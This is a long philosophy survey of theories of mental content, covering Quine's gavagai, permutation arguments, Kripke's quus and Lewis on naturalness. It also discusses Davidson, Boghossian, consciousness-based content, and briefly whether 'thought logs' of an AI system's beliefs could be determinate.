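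The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit, so a yes seems to show that "gavagai" means the whole animal. But first she has to know which of the speaker's expressions means "is the same as". If the expression she uses means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes also fits translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have developed this kind of test further. Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway reply that the linguist can always adjust the rest of the translation to fit the answers. The adjusted translation may attribute odd beliefs to the speaker, but that doesn't rule it out, because people can have odd beliefs.

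Quine counted only behaviour as evidence. The theories in the previous section allow more, but it isn't clear that the extra facts help. An experimenter can show a frog a pellet without a fly, but nobody can show a person a rabbit without an undetached rabbit part. If R is the state of the speaker's brain when he sees a rabbit, then

P(rabbit present | R) = P(undetached rabbit part present | R)

in every kind of light and at every distance, and R carries exactly as much information about one as about the other. Selection has the same difficulty. Any ancestor who benefited from catching a rabbit caught its undetached parts at the same moment. Fodor's asymmetric dependence doesn't obviously help either, since a change that stopped rabbits from causing R would presumably stop their parts from causing it.

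"Gavagai" is true on the same occasions whichever translation we choose. Quine also argued that equally good translations can differ in whether a whole sentence is true, and he considered this argument deeper. Two scientific theories can agree about everything observable and differ about the rest. A translator who has matched all of a speaker's observation sentences with her own could attribute either theory to him, and Quine held that nothing would make one attribution correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet we don't conclude that physics has no facts. Quine replied that translation differs from physics because the choice between translations remains open even after we have settled every physical fact.

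This reply depends on his view that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about when speakers assent and dissent. Robert Kirk objects that anyone who accepts both this and the claim that those facts are compatible with several translations has already accepted indeterminacy, without needing the argument about scientific theories. Lewis would not accept the first claim, since his P includes everything that goes on inside Karl.

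### Swapping the objects

Hilary Putnam popularised an argument that works best against theories that start from whole sentences. On such a theory, we first find out which sentences are true, or when people use them, and each word then has the meaning it is given in the best account of those sentences. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, explains that the argument gives names strange referents and predicates strange meanings to match, so that the changes cancel out in whole sentences.

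Suppose the world contains only Ana, Karl and London. Ana lives in London and Karl does not. The deviant interpretation replaces Ana with Karl, Karl with London, and London with Ana.

| Expression | Standard interpretation | Deviant interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Karl |
| "Karl" | Karl | London |
| "London" | London | Ana |
| "is a city" | London | Ana |
| "is a person" | Ana and Karl | Karl and London |
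| "lives in" | Ana to London | Karl to Ana |

"London is a city" is true on both the standard and the deviant interpretation. On the deviant one, "London" refers to Ana and "is a city" applies to her. "Karl is a city" is false on both, because on the deviant one "Karl" refers to London and "is a city" does not apply to London. "Ana lives in London" is true on both, because on the deviant one "Ana" refers to Karl and "lives in" relates Karl to Ana. "Karl lives in London" is false on both.

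This works for any number of objects. Let φ be the swap, which gives each object exactly one stand-in and uses each object as a stand-in exactly once. If a name refers to a and a predicate applies to the members of a set S, then on the deviant interpretation the name refers to φ(a) and the predicate applies to the stand-ins of the members of S. And

φ(a) is a stand-in for a member of S if and only if a is a member of S.

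So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" do too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Something is a city" also stays true, since the swap gives every city a stand-in. Putnam sketched an extension to claims about what could have been the case, so we can't rule out the deviant interpretation by asking what would be true if Karl moved to London.

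How much this matters for belief depends partly on what propositions are. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, we can carry out the swap in each world separately, and "Ana lives in London" is still true in the same worlds. Someone who accepts the sentence then believes the same thing on either interpretation. If a proposition is instead a structure with Ana and London as constituents, that person believes different things on the two interpretations.

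An obvious objection is that people learned the name "Ana" through dealings with Ana, not with Karl. Williams accepts that permutation arguments fail against theories that appeal to such causal links, though he thinks Quine's rabbits may still be a problem for them. Putnam answered that a causal requirement is just more theory. We would have to state it in words, and a deviant interpretation could reinterpret the word "cause" as well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that the correct interpretation has to respect the actual causal links, which is different from making our sentences about causal links come out true. Lewis admits that a sceptic can always ask what gives the words of this reply their meaning. A defender who must answer that question every time can't win the debate, though he may still be right.

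### Plus and quus

Pautz, in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, describes Karl as confident that 68 plus 57 will always make 125. Saul Kripke asked in 1982, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, what could make a thought like this a thought about addition. Suppose that Karl has never yet added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines another function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
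- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer Karl has given so far is correct for both functions. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57 and he says "125". That is right if he has always meant plus, but if he has always meant quus, he should have said "5". If Karl says he follows a rule, such as putting two heaps of stones together and counting the result, we can reinterpret "count" in the same way, because he has only ever counted heaps of limited size.

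Kripke argued that Karl's dispositions can't settle which function he meant. Karl was disposed to say "125" even before anyone asked, and this does tell against quus as defined above. But his dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them. We can define a new quus that differs from plus only for those numbers, and it fits his dispositions just as well. Karl is also disposed to make mistakes. If he tends to forget to carry, he will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If he meant whichever function fits his dispositions, 115 would be the correct answer, and he could never make a mistake.

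We can't explain which function Karl means by asking what he would say if he had unlimited memory and made no mistakes. A mistake here is an answer that departs from the function he means, so the explanation would be circular.

Facts about Karl's brain help a little more. Suppose his brain adds column by column, and no step checks whether a number has reached 57. That is a good reason to reject the original quus. But Karl's brain is as finite as his dispositions and sometimes fails to carry, so we still need a standard by which those failures count as faults. Kripke made the same point about adding machines, arguing that what a machine would do if it never broke down depends on what we count as breaking down. Teleosemantics offers a standard, the mechanism's function, but it bases that function on evolution and learning, which have acted on only a limited number of sums.

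### How specialists judge the record

In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a Brains blog post from about 2010, the philosopher Gualtiero described a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University. By his recollection, they told him that everyone there regarded the attempt to explain content in natural terms as a failure. He thought the attempt might have partly succeeded, and asked for other opinions.

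Frances Egan, who thought she was one of the three, did not remember any claim about what everyone at Rutgers thought. But she held that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as specific as those we take mental states to have. Any natural relation that a thought has to cows, it also has to cow stages and undetached cow parts, and she doubted that minor changes to the theories would help. Daniel Weiskopf agreed. He thought the problem probably couldn't be solved without strong, arguably non-naturalistic assumptions about which properties can be part of content.

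Ryder disagreed. The visual system has a mechanism for tracking objects. He argued that evolution selected it for tracking objects, not undetached parts of objects, because the most natural causal explanation of its selection mentions objects. Similarly, we say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. He added that a rabbit has different causal powers from any one of its parts. Its liver, for example, reflects light differently. All the parts taken together do have the rabbit's powers, but Ryder thinks they are the rabbit, so they are not a rival candidate.

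He expected critics to say that he was assuming what he needed to prove. He replied that if no way of dividing up the world is more natural than any other, mental states have nothing objective to be about, and that a theory of content does not have to settle that question.

Ryder's reply deals well with livers and ears, but it is less clear that it deals with rabbit stages, since a rabbit stage reflects light exactly as the rabbit does at that moment. Someone can also believe that nature has objective divisions while doubting that those divisions single out whole rabbits. Ken Aizawa, another commenter, pointed out that a preference for whole objects doesn't help with the frog, because a small dark moving thing is as much a whole object as a fly.

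Others in Gualtiero's discussion were wary of drawing conclusions from past failures. Pautz, who also thinks the reductive theories fail, said that their record of failure is not a very strong argument by itself. One commenter remarked that failure is ubiquitous among philosophical theories. The commenters chose to join in, so their views aren't a survey of the field. Their comments also predate the books by Neander and Williams described in the previous section.

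### Lewis's appeal to naturalness

Lewis had already defended a more general version of Ryder's assumption. He argued in *Putnam's Paradox* that some things and classes are more eligible to be meant than others, because their boundaries follow objective similarities and differences in nature. The coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up an object, but that object is a poor candidate for the meaning of a word. Silver things form a more eligible class than green things. Green things form a more eligible class than grue things, which are green before a certain date and blue afterwards.

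Eligibility is a matter of degree, and other considerations can outweigh it. Lewis referred to his odd object, for example, and the word "grue" refers to a property with low eligibility. The correct interpretation best balances making what people say true with giving their words eligible referents.

Lewis bases degrees of eligibility on physics. He takes the most natural properties to be fundamental physical ones, such as mass and charge, and counts other properties as less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Cats and puddles need long definitions, but a random assortment of objects would need a far longer one.

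This gives a good answer to the permutation argument. On the deviant interpretation, "is a city" applies to whatever stands in for a city, so to define that meaning we have to define cities and then add the swap. As Williams puts it, if the standard definition takes n symbols, the only deviant definition we have will generally take at least n + 1. The same answer seems to work for quus, since we define it by adding a clause to the definition of plus.

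In a footnote, however, Lewis concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem at most a little less eligible than rabbits.

Williams has a good argument that "natural" is not just a name for whatever we wanted our words to mean. It is based on Lewis's account of the laws of nature, in which the laws belong to the theory that best combines simplicity, strength and fit with the facts. But anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a word for it. If T is a long theory of physics, and "P" stands for the property of being such that T is true, then the one-line theory "Something is P" seems to be as strong as T. To exclude tricks like this, Lewis requires us to write theories out in terms of natural properties before we compare them. So he needs naturalness to explain laws, whatever he thinks about meaning. If interpreting people also means finding the simplest theory that fits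 the data, the preference for natural meanings follows without any special assumption about language.

But Williams then shows that this standard can give absurd results. By a standard theorem of logic, any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, and we can make the interpretation be about numbers. For example, the theory "there is a dog, and there is something that is not a dog" is true if 0 and 1 are all that exists and "dog" applies only to 0. Suppose that everything people regard as too obvious to question is consistent and doesn't require infinitely many things. Then an interpretation about numbers will make all of it true, and we can specify that interpretation with a finite list, however long.

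The length of the list of numbers doesn't depend on what dogs are made of. Imagine a world just like ours down to the level of quarks, except that quarks are made of smaller things, which are made of still smaller things, and so on for many layers. Each layer makes the definition of "dog" in terms of the most basic properties longer. With enough layers, that definition is longer than the list, so the interpretation about numbers beats the ordinary one on Lewis's standard. Williams doesn't claim that it would beat every other interpretation. But whichever one won would be nothing like what we would expect, even though people in that world talk about their dogs and live just as we do.

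A defender could respond by treating some large-scale properties, such as being a dog, as natural in their own right. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* considers a response of this kind under the name macronaturalism. Whether naturalness is still an independent fact depends on why we count those properties as natural. If biologists need the category of dogs to state their generalisations, our reason is independent of the word "dog". If we count the property as natural because "dog" ought to mean dogs, we have only restated the answer we wanted. But biology also has many generalisations about ears and livers, so this response seems unlikely to favour rabbits over rabbit parts.

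*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that critics have misread Lewis, that the slogan "meaning is use plus naturalness" is at best a rough guide to his theory, and that the theory escapes the objection in Williams (2007). Williams does target a simplified view, on which an interpretation only has to make common-sense sentences true. Lewis also asks what Karl, the person being interpreted, ought to believe given his evidence. This makes it harder to interpret Karl as thinking about numbers when a dog is barking at him. But Lewis says that starting with attitudes instead of language would only relocate the problem.

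Naturalness therefore seems to be more than a restatement of the wanted answer. It gives good grounds for rejecting swapped referents and quus, but it does little to settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. There is also no agreed way to measure it for everyday categories.

### Thought logs

Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for thought logging, which means recording an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and so adopts the goal of making that move.

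*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises this problem for thought logging, which would record an AI system's beliefs and desires. If a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, there is no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation, not that thought logging is useless.

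Suppose a second log lists a desire to lose and a judgment that the queen move will lose. Chalmers mentions the principle that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. Both logs satisfy this principle, but users would get very different impressions of the program from them.

However, the objection applies only to interpretationists, and Chalmers also appeals to information and lets his interpreter look at the program's internal states. Suppose researchers find a state that rises and falls with the program's chances of winning, and that the program chooses moves that raise it. If the second log were correct, this state would have to represent the program's chances of losing, even though it correlates with its chances of winning. That is a good reason to reject that log. But the same evidence wouldn't show whether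 the program represents its queen or the queen's undetached parts. Rejecting interpretationism, as the abstract suggests, would therefore remove only some of the indeterminacy.

### How much indeterminacy a complete theory could accept

Lewis distinguishes moderate indeterminacy, where the rival interpretations have much in common, from the radical kind that would follow if Putnam's argument succeeded. His example of the moderate kind, taken from Hartry Field, is Newton's word "mass", which imperfectly fits two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes, rest mass and relativistic mass. Nothing seems to settle which one Newton meant, but they are almost equal at ordinary speeds, so his claims about falling apples are close to the truth on either reading. Lewis thinks nobody should deny that moderate indeterminacy exists.

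A complete theory could allow for indeterminate content by giving each state a set of admissible contents. A belief would be true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The theory would have to select whole interpretations rather than assign contents to each state separately. Suppose a speaker points to a rabbit's ear and foot and thinks that this gavagai is the same as that one. His thought is true if it is about rabbits and sameness, and also if it is about rabbit parts and being part of the same rabbit. But it is false if it is about rabbit parts and sameness, because an ear is not a foot. A theory that allowed this last combination would count a plainly true thought as neither true nor false.

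Some indeterminacy would be unacceptable in any theory. If the admissible interpretations were just those that make Karl's beliefs true, he could never believe anything false. Swapping the objects doesn't have this effect, because it preserves falsehoods as well as truths. If Karl wrongly believes that he lives in London, his belief is false on the deviant interpretation too. But there would be no fact about which city he has in mind, or whether he has a city in mind at all. Donald Davidson was willing to accept this, but Williams finds it unacceptable, partly because he thinks it would interfere with deductive reasoning.

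If quus departs from plus only for numbers too large for anyone to read, every sum Karl can do still has a determinate answer. But he may believe that adding one whole number to another never gives a result smaller than either of them. This is true of plus and false of quus, so if nothing settles which function he means, his belief is neither true nor false. That seems hard to accept, since people appear to understand general laws of arithmetic.

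For desires, a useful test is whether the same outcomes would satisfy the rival contents. Wanting to catch a rabbit and wanting to catch an undetached rabbit part would be satisfied at the same moment, so a thought log could just record "rabbit". Quine similarly held that translators have good practical reasons to choose "rabbit", even though no fact makes it the only correct choice. But a log would be of little use if it could not distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose, since different outcomes satisfy those desires.

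Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock argue against Quine that people know what they mean. When Ana thinks about a rabbit, she seems to know that she is not thinking about its undetached parts. A defender of indeterminacy can reply that if she says "I mean rabbits, not rabbit parts", her sentence is true on every admissible interpretation, because each one reinterprets "rabbit", "part" and "mean" together. This reply explains why she would insist on the sentence, but it probably won't satisfy someone who thinks she knows more than just that it is true.

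## Whether content can be reduced to physical facts, and whether it needs to be

Suppose the physical facts do settle that Karl is thinking about a rabbit. It might still be impossible to say in physical terms how they settle it. Beliefs supervene on the physical facts if no two people could differ in what they believe without differing physically. Beliefs reduce to the physical facts if we can also state, without words such as "believes" or "means", what it takes to have each belief. Lewis took supervenience for granted, but reduction is harder to achieve. Hegarty (2021), in *A Dilemma for Naturalistic Theories of Intentionality*, quotes the standard that Jerry Fodor set for it, a statement of the form

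"R represents S" is true if and only if C

where the description of condition C doesn't mention meanings or minds. Some philosophers have argued that nobody could supply C for beliefs, and others that nobody needs to.

### Davidson on rationality and laws

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), defends three claims that look inconsistent:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. For example, an approaching ship can cause Karl to believe that a ship is approaching.
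2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict laws predict or explain mental events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that the first two claims seem to imply strict laws of the form P → M, where P is a kind of physical event and M a kind of mental event. Davidson answers that laws cover events only under certain descriptions. In his view, when Karl comes to believe that a ship is approaching, that event is also an event in his brain. A law can cover it when we describe it physically, even if no law mentions the belief.

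Davidson's third claim, that no law could tie beliefs strictly to physical states, is the one that threatens a theory of content. Suppose a neuroscientist finds the same brain state, N, in everyone she has tested who believes that it is raining. She proposes a law that anyone in N has this belief, but then finds Karl in N while he is hanging out his washing and telling Ana what a dry day it is. Her law implies that Karl believes it is raining. But an interpreter has to find him "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as far as possible, and so would say that he doesn't believe it is raining. Davidson thinks that this standard of rationality is part of what makes a state a belief. Physics has no such standard, so he concludes that no strict law could connect beliefs to physical states.

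The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* adds that Davidson also relies on the fact that interpreters never have all the evidence. What Karl does tomorrow may lead us to reinterpret what he did today. This isn't a problem for Lewis, whose imaginary knower has all the physical facts about Karl at once.

The point about rationality is more serious, but it mainly counts against linking beliefs to brain states one at a time. Lewis instead looks for the whole set of beliefs and desires that best fits Karl's whole physical condition and history, with rationality as one constraint on the fit. Lewis takes the washing into account, so it isn't an exception to his theory. Davidson himself accepted that the mental supervenes on the physical. If this holds for all possible people, the physical facts about Karl and his surroundings guarantee his beliefs, even if nobody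 can state the guarantee without using the word "rational".

Jackman objects in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws* that Davidson blurs different ways of understanding the ideal of rationality, and that no consistent understanding of it supports Davidson's conclusion. A simple version of this worry is that nobody is perfectly rational, so perfect rationality can't be what makes people's states beliefs. But if believers only have to be rational most of the time, it is hard to see why a physical condition could not guarantee that.

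Davidson's conclusion is also limited to strict laws. In *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, McGinn distinguishes these from generalisations that are only probable or hold only when other things are equal. If 99 per cent of people in N believe that it is raining, N could be very useful for a thought log. But a complete theory would also have to explain why Karl is an exception.

### Boghossian on background beliefs

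Davidson's argument applies to any physical account of belief. Paul Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* (1991) argues only against theories on which a thought's content depends on what causes it. To allow for mistakes, defenders of these theories usually describe what Boghossian calls a type 1 situation, in which only magpies could cause the thought "there's a magpie". They say that the thought means magpie because magpies are its only cause in that situation. The description of the situation can't mention what anyone means or believes, since the theory is supposed to explain that.

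The trouble is that what people come to believe depends on what they believe already. Suppose Ana is in Australia and sees a currawong, another black and white bird. She thinks that there are no currawongs in Australia, so she concludes that it is a magpie. Or she trusts the Pope about everything, and he has told her that this bird is a magpie. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything could cause the thought. A type 1 situation therefore has to exclude all of them:

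not-B<sub>1</sub> and not-B<sub>2</sub> and not-B<sub>3</sub> and …

Each B is a set of beliefs that could lead someone from a thing that isn't a magpie to the thought of a magpie. Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, follows Alexander Miller in identifying two objections. The first is that the list of such sets never ends, so nobody can state the condition. The second is that each set consists of beliefs with particular contents, so the theory is circular.

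Because any belief can affect any other in this way, philosophers call belief formation holistic. Holism about content is a further claim, which Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* defines as the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. The opposite view, atomism, is that content doesn't depend on the web at all. Boghossian's argument doesn't assume holism about content, because even an atomist who tries to define "magpie" by its causes has to find a situation in which currawongs don't cause it.

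Fodor thought his theory avoided the difficulty because it compares causal laws instead of describing an ideal situation. Boghossian replies that the theory still depends on one. He reads it as saying that "water" means H<sub>2</sub>O because, in the nearest possible world where only one kind of thing causes "water" thoughts, that thing is H<sub>2</sub>O. He then imagines another liquid, XYZ, that people would mistake for water. A tiny change in the tissue of our noses might let us recognise XYZ infallibly by its smell, whereas making H<sub>2</sub>O equally unmistakable might take enormous changes. The physically nearest such world could then be one where only XYZ causes "water" thoughts, and the theory would imply that our word means XYZ. Fodor answers that to reach that world we would also have to change people's intention to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as their local samples.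 But intentions already have content, so Fodor can't give this change extra weight on the grounds that it involves one.

Boghossian has another argument, which doesn't involve misleading beliefs. He imagines a substance, ABC, that humans could tell apart from water only in gravity too strong for a human body to survive. ABC would therefore cause the same thoughts as water in any situation we could be in, so an informational theory implies that our word "water" means water-or-ABC. Fodor suggested counting only things that have actually caused the thought, which rules out ABC if it exists only on Pluto. But if our rivers contained traces of ABC, we would surely count it as an impurity rather than as water. Fodor's suggestion also makes it hard to explain how anyone could have a simple concept of something that has never existed, such as a unicorn.

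Podlaskowski answers the argument from background beliefs by holding that a thought's content depends on a network of dispositions, not a single one. The network includes dispositions to move from one thought to another. Suppose Ana finds magpie droppings and thinks that there are magpies about, partly because she is disposed to accept that droppings of this kind mean magpies. Her background belief doesn't have to be absent, because the disposition behind it helps give her thought its content. We can describe the network as a set of dispositions to use symbols, without saying what the symbols mean.

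This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but Podlaskowski still needs appropriate conditions in which the dispositions show themselves, and he leaves those conditions unspecified. If every disposition counts, Ana's trust in the Pope helps determine what she means by "magpie", and she never has quite the same thought about magpies as someone who doesn't trust him. If only some count, we need to know which, and Chalmers's inferential theory has the same gap.

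Podlaskowski also mentions McManus's reply that any claim about what happens when other things are equal has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, matches light when we strike them, unless they are wet, or there is no oxygen, and so on. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the list never ends. But we can describe damp and a lack of oxygen without mentioning lit matches, whereas the exceptions in Ana's case are all further beliefs.

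Boghossian's argument has most force for beliefs. It has little force against theories of simple perception, since a frog's beliefs don't affect whether a fly makes its cell fire. It also has little force against interpretationists, who don't need a situation free of error. The argument therefore gives a good reason to doubt, as defenders of layered theories already do, that a causal theory of perception will extend to thought.

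### Consciousness as the source of content

Some philosophers think that causal and functional theories address the wrong thing. When Ana hears drumming overhead, it seems to her that something is hitting the roof. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that experiences have content of this kind just because of what it is like to have them. A brain in a vat with exactly Ana's experiences would seem to hear the same drumming, whatever its history and surroundings. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), Angela Mendelovici defends the stronger view that all original content, which is content that doesn't derive from other content, comes from consciousness. The written word "rain" lacks original content because it means rain only through people who think about rain.

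In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Gualtiero Piccinini objects that this cannot work as a general theory because many mental states with content are unconscious. He would explain the unconscious cases first, in terms of internal representations that play the right roles, and bring in consciousness only where it is needed. Ana's belief about umbrellas while she is asleep is the kind of state he has in mind, and so, presumably, is the activity of an edge detector in her visual system, which never becomes conscious.

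Mendelovici replied under his post, on behalf of herself and David Bourget. They accept that scientists have made progress in explaining the kind of representation that appears in theories of the brain, which they call one of the "easy" problems. The "hard" problem is to explain the aboutness that we notice in everyday cases, such as seeing a blue cup or thinking that 2+2=4. The two kinds of aboutness might turn out to be the same, but Mendelovici says somebody has to show this. She and Bourget think it isn't enough to show that a brain state can misrepresent, because states without the kind of aboutness we notice can misrepresent too.

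The dispute is only partly about what to call content. Mendelovici and Bourget give colour as a case where existing physical theories seem to give the wrong answer. A visual state may reliably track how a surface reflects light, but a blue cup just looks blue, not as if it reflects light in a certain way. Adam Pautz gave a related reason for rejecting these theories in the discussion Gualtiero started about psychosemantics at Rutgers. He thinks the content of sensory experience depends on what is inside the subject, which would rule out both Fodor's theory and Millikan's.

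Even if consciousness is necessary for content, it may not be enough. John Searle imagined himself in a room, following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He understands English but not Chinese, and he attributes the difference to his conscious grasp of what English words mean. Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, grants that Searle has conscious episodes when he reads English but denies that they give the words their content. In Schweizer's view, they explain only why it seems to Searle that his thoughts are really about things. Someone who agrees with Mendelovici could reply that this seeming is itself a state with content, so Schweizer has admitted what he wanted to deny. This reply looks good for simple experiences but is less convincing for a thought about democracy, since it isn't clear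 that any particular experience goes with such a thought.

If content depends on consciousness, a purely functional theory of AI systems would leave out something important. Such a theory might correctly describe a chess program as aiming to win, and we could use that description to predict its moves. But if the program had no experiences, then on Mendelovici's view its aim would have no original content. A functional theory could cover original content only if the right functions were also enough for consciousness, and showing this would require a theory of consciousness. Chalmers thinks that the gap between computation and consciousness is much wider than the gap between computation and attitudes, and that there may be no gap for generalised attitudes if we define them functionally from the start. A thought log of generalised attitudes could therefore succeed even if Mendelovici is right.

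### What the halting problem limits

Chalmers warns that we might be unable to work out a system's attitudes if they depended on whether a computation halts. This difficulty comes from mathematics rather than the nature of mind. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose there were such a method, H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, p, and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "yes" and halts if H outputs "no". When D is given its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

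Chalmers adds that this result limits us at least if we are algorithmic. Even then, each program either halts or runs forever. On an invented theory, a machine believes that it is raining if and only if a certain part of its program eventually halts. This theory could be true, and it would determine whether each machine has that belief, even though nobody could work out the answer in every case. So the halting problem might limit how far we can apply a complete theory of content, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

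For current AI systems, even this limit is less important than it sounds. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. A single pass through a standard transformer therefore always ends. Producing a long text takes many passes and might go on for ever, but then another fact helps. Suppose the model always chooses its most probable next word, and only the last n words affect the choice. With a vocabulary of V words, there are at most

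V<sup>n</sup>

different windows of n words. If the model doesn't stop, some window must eventually come up again, and from then on the text repeats itself endlessly. So in principle we can always find out whether the model will stop. In practice, with 50,000 words and a window of 1,000, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> windows, far too many to check.

The halting problem arises for an AI system that can write to an unlimited external memory, because such a system could run any program. Real computers have limited memory, so in practice the obstacle is the size of the calculation.

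### Accepting content without a reduction

Much of the motivation for seeking a reduction comes from a thought Fodor expressed in the slogan "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian questions this. Physicists don't list aboutness among their basic properties, but it doesn't obviously follow that only what depends on those properties is real. He contrasts beliefs with moral properties. Anyone who understands moral words knows that two cases alike in every other respect must be morally alike, but nothing in the concept of belief tells us that two physically alike people must have the same beliefs.

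However, Boghossian admits that anyone who accepts supervenience has something to explain. It would be mysterious if a certain arrangement of molecules simply guaranteed that someone believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell, and a reduction would remove the mystery. He also suspects that the need to explain how beliefs can cause actions might give us a reason to accept supervenience. So the demand for a reduction is reasonable, even if Fodor's slogan doesn't justify it.

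Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that content doesn't need to be reduced to physical facts, because representation is already a basic kind in a successful science, the psychology of perception, and doesn't need a definition from another science. Someone who looks at a round plate from the side gets an elliptical image on the retina but still sees the plate as round. Psychologists explain how the visual system does this, and they treat illusions as cases where the same sort of process gives an inaccurate result. Their explanations depend on the difference between accurate and inaccurate perception.

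According to Hegarty, Burge thinks biological function can't replace this difference. He calls the problem a "root mismatch", because biological functions are about practical success and representation is about accuracy. For example, a rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about there being a fox, but it may live longer than a more accurate rabbit. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that her theory also distinguishes accuracy from practical success. On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal is false whenever there is no food, whether or not the frog is harmed. This reply shows that teleosemantics can allow for error, but not that psychologists need the theory, which is the more important question for Burge.

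Hegarty mentions Alex Morgan's objection that Burge's account of representation also applies to the internal states of some plants. If Morgan is right, Burge hasn't made it any easier to separate minds from other things by avoiding reducing content to physical facts.

We can't decide whether a theory of representation has failed until we know what it is a theory of, a question Stephen Stich raised in his 1992 article *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* A philosopher might want to describe the everyday concept people use when they say what someone believes, or whatever cognitive scientists have discovered, which could differ from the everyday concept as much as chemistry differs from common sense about water. In an earlier chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich observes that we can learn fairly accurately what people's concept of a couch applies to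 by showing them furniture and asking which pieces are couches, but that we learn much less about what counts as a diamond by showing them gemlike stones and asking which are diamonds.

A theory of the everyday concept may never be tidy. Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, an old woman who is losing her memory. She still says that President McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer knows what an assassination is, or whether McKinley is dead. Most people deny that she still believes he was assassinated, but there seems to be no exact moment when she stopped. Stich also thinks that the right description of a belief varies with the setting in which we ask. If so, no precise condition C will match everyday usage, and this would not be the fault of any theory. Swampman is a good test of which project someone is engaged in, because people's reactions to him are important evidence about the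 everyday concept but may be as poor a guide to a scientific kind as guesses about gemlike stones.

Frances Egan, whose doubts about naturalistic theories came up in the discussion of Rutgers, proposes to divide the work differently. On her account, a computational theory of vision describes a mechanism by the mathematical function that it computes. Her standard example comes from David Marr's theory of how we see edges. If I is the pattern of light intensity on the retina, an early stage of vision computes something like

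∇²G ∗ I

Here G blurs the pattern slightly, ∇² measures how the rate of change in brightness changes, and ∗ means the system applies this filter at every point. The result crosses zero where brightness changes fastest, which is often at the edge of an object. Egan says the mathematical description is the theory proper, and "it represents edges" is a gloss, a helpful comment that connects the mathematics with what we wanted to know about vision. If someone wired the same mechanism to a microphone, it would compute the same function, but the gloss about edges would no longer be appropriate.

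Her account explains why scientists can talk freely about representation while philosophers still disagree about what determines it. The gloss only has to suit the purposes of the people using it, so there doesn't have to be a further fact about whether the frog's cell means fly or food. But the account doesn't get rid of content altogether, because it still specifies which function the mechanism computes, and the problem of plus and quus is about how to determine that. Schweizer makes a similar point about computation in general, that any formal system of symbols has many possible interpretations, including non-standard ones even for arithmetic. Beliefs are also harder to treat as a gloss. When Ana takes her umbrella because she believes that it is raining, it isn't clear which mathematical description would be the real explanation.

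### Doing without content altogether

A more radical response is to deny that beliefs and desires exist. According to Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, Quine reached this view by combining two claims. He agreed with Roderick Chisholm that we can't restate claims about beliefs without using words about the mind. He also held that only the things in our best scientific theories exist, and that these theories are physical. Chisholm didn't conclude from the first claim that beliefs and desires don't exist. Wilfrid Sellars and many others have argued that our everyday psychology predicts behaviour well enough to give us good reason to think it is true.

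Patricia and Paul Churchland start instead from everyday psychology, which they consider a crude theory that science may replace. Schweizer, whose position is closer to Egan's, keeps computational explanations of the mind but drops the traditional idea that minds have intrinsic content. He compares this with how physicists treated the atom, which was once defined as indivisible. When they learned that atoms have parts, they changed the definition and kept the word.

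Reductionists can also end up with eliminativism without meaning to. Hegarty points out that their conditions for content tend to apply too widely. For example, Kim Sterelny complained that on Millikan's theory saliva represents food. If having original content is what makes a state mental, then the saliva is in a mental state. Hegarty counts this result as eliminativism because the category of the mental is now so different from the ordinary one. If something else makes a state mental, then explaining content is only a small part of explaining the mind.

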